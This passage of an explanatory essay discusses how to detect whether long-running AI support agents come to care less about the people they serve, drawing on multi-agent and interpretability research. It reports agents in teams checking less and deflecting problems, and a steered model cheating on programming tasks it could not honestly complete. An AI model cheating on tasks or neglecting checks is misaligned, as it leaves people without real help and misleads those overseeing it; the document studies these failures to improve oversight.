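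Short tests may miss such changes. OpenAI found unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed in an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. It paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and resumed use under monitoring. The behaviour may have had nothing to do with concern for people, but a manager who relies on ten-minute tests of a year-old agent runs a similar risk of missing a problem.

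### When several agents share the job

If the housing association splits its support agent into separate agents for calls, the wardens' rota and records, each might check on tenants less than a single agent would. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility* and have studied it since the 1960s in bystanders who fail to help when others are present.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that teams of language-model agents working on software and consulting tasks acted less safely than single agents, even though developers had trained each agent to behave safely. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and ignored or deflected problems more often. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help.

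An agent with a care weight of 1 can behave this way. In an earlier example, a phone call to a tenant added 4.5 points on average and took away 2, so the agent made it. If the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that another agent will call her, its own call adds only 1.8 points, less than the 2 it takes away, so it doesn't call. This is recalibration if the other agent does call 60% of the time. If all three agents reason the same way, nobody calls, and their shared estimate is wrong.

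A named lead can no longer assume that someone else will check, so the effect of naming one supports diffusion of responsibility over a general loss of concern. This evidence isn't conclusive, since an agent might check only because checking is now its assigned task. These agents also looked after software and clients, and agents that look after distressed people might behave differently.

### Looking inside the model

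All these studies infer a cause from behaviour. With an AI model, researchers can also examine the calculations behind a reply. At each step the model produces a long list of numbers, and they look for *directions*, which are combinations of these numbers that rise and fall with a concept or trait.

Anthropic's 2025 research on persona vectors found directions for traits such as sycophancy by comparing a model's average internal activity when it displays a trait with its average activity when it doesn't. Adding a trait's direction to that activity makes the model display the trait more. An engineer could look for a direction for callousness in the same way.

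Anthropic's 2026 research on emotion concepts found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activations for emotions such as fear and calm. When a user claimed to have taken increasingly dangerous doses of a painkiller, the fear direction became more active and the calm direction less so. Strengthening a direction for desperation made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks it couldn't honestly complete. These findings don't establish that the model feels anything. The directions mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the current passage, so a weak signal late in a conversation may only reflect a routine latest message, such as a question about a pharmacy's opening hours.

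Suppose an engineer finds that a "distress" direction in the support agent is as active in month twelve as it was in month one, although the agent now helps less. This alone doesn't establish that the agent still recognises distress but gives it less weight, because the direction may be active whenever a tenant is upset without affecting whether the agent sends a warden. Similarly, a human brain response that was larger for painful pictures did not predict how much pain people saw in them.

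The engineer would first have to show that the direction tracks distress and not just words such as "crying". It should activate when a tenant says in a flat tone that she is on the floor and can't get up, but not when someone quotes a sad song. The engineer should check this in short and long contexts, because a method developed on short conversations may give wrong readings on long ones.

An agent can also recognise signs of distress without believing that they indicate a crisis. Agent A recognises the signs but puts the chance of a real emergency at 11%. The engineer therefore needs a separate internal measure of the agent's estimate, p, and evidence that p hasn't fallen either.

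The next step is to change that estimate artificially and measure how much the agent's choice changes. In the rule for helping, the case for sending someone is w × p × b, so raising p strengthens it in proportion to w × b. With a benefit of 10, raising p by 0.2 adds 2 points when w is 1 but only 0.8 when w is 0.4. If the same increase in p has 40% as much effect on the later agent as on the earlier one, w × b has fallen by 60%. The agent may care less (a lower w), or it may have come to believe that visits do less good (a lower b), so the engineer has to use cases where both versions expect the same benefit. Both must also be close to undecided, since an agent that is already certain to help can't become more likely to.

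Other comparisons can rule out less interesting explanations:

- Pushing the model's activity in a random direction by the same amount shows whether any disturbance would have had the same effect.
- Raising the agent's estimate that a boiler is leaking shows whether all its beliefs now influence its choices less.
- Repeating the original instructions, or removing a predecessor's notes, shows whether the change came from the context.

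The work is easier with today's models because the early and late versions have the same parameters, so a direction found in one has a fair chance of meaning the same in the other. In a brain-like agent, a year of learning could change what the direction means, and the engineer would then have to find and test it again.

This sequence is a proposal. If it gave a care weight of 0.4, the engineer could check that against behaviour. In the cost trials, with certain distress and a benefit of 10, the agent should stop helping when the cost reaches about 4. If it keeps helping until the cost reaches 10, the internal measurement is probably wrong.
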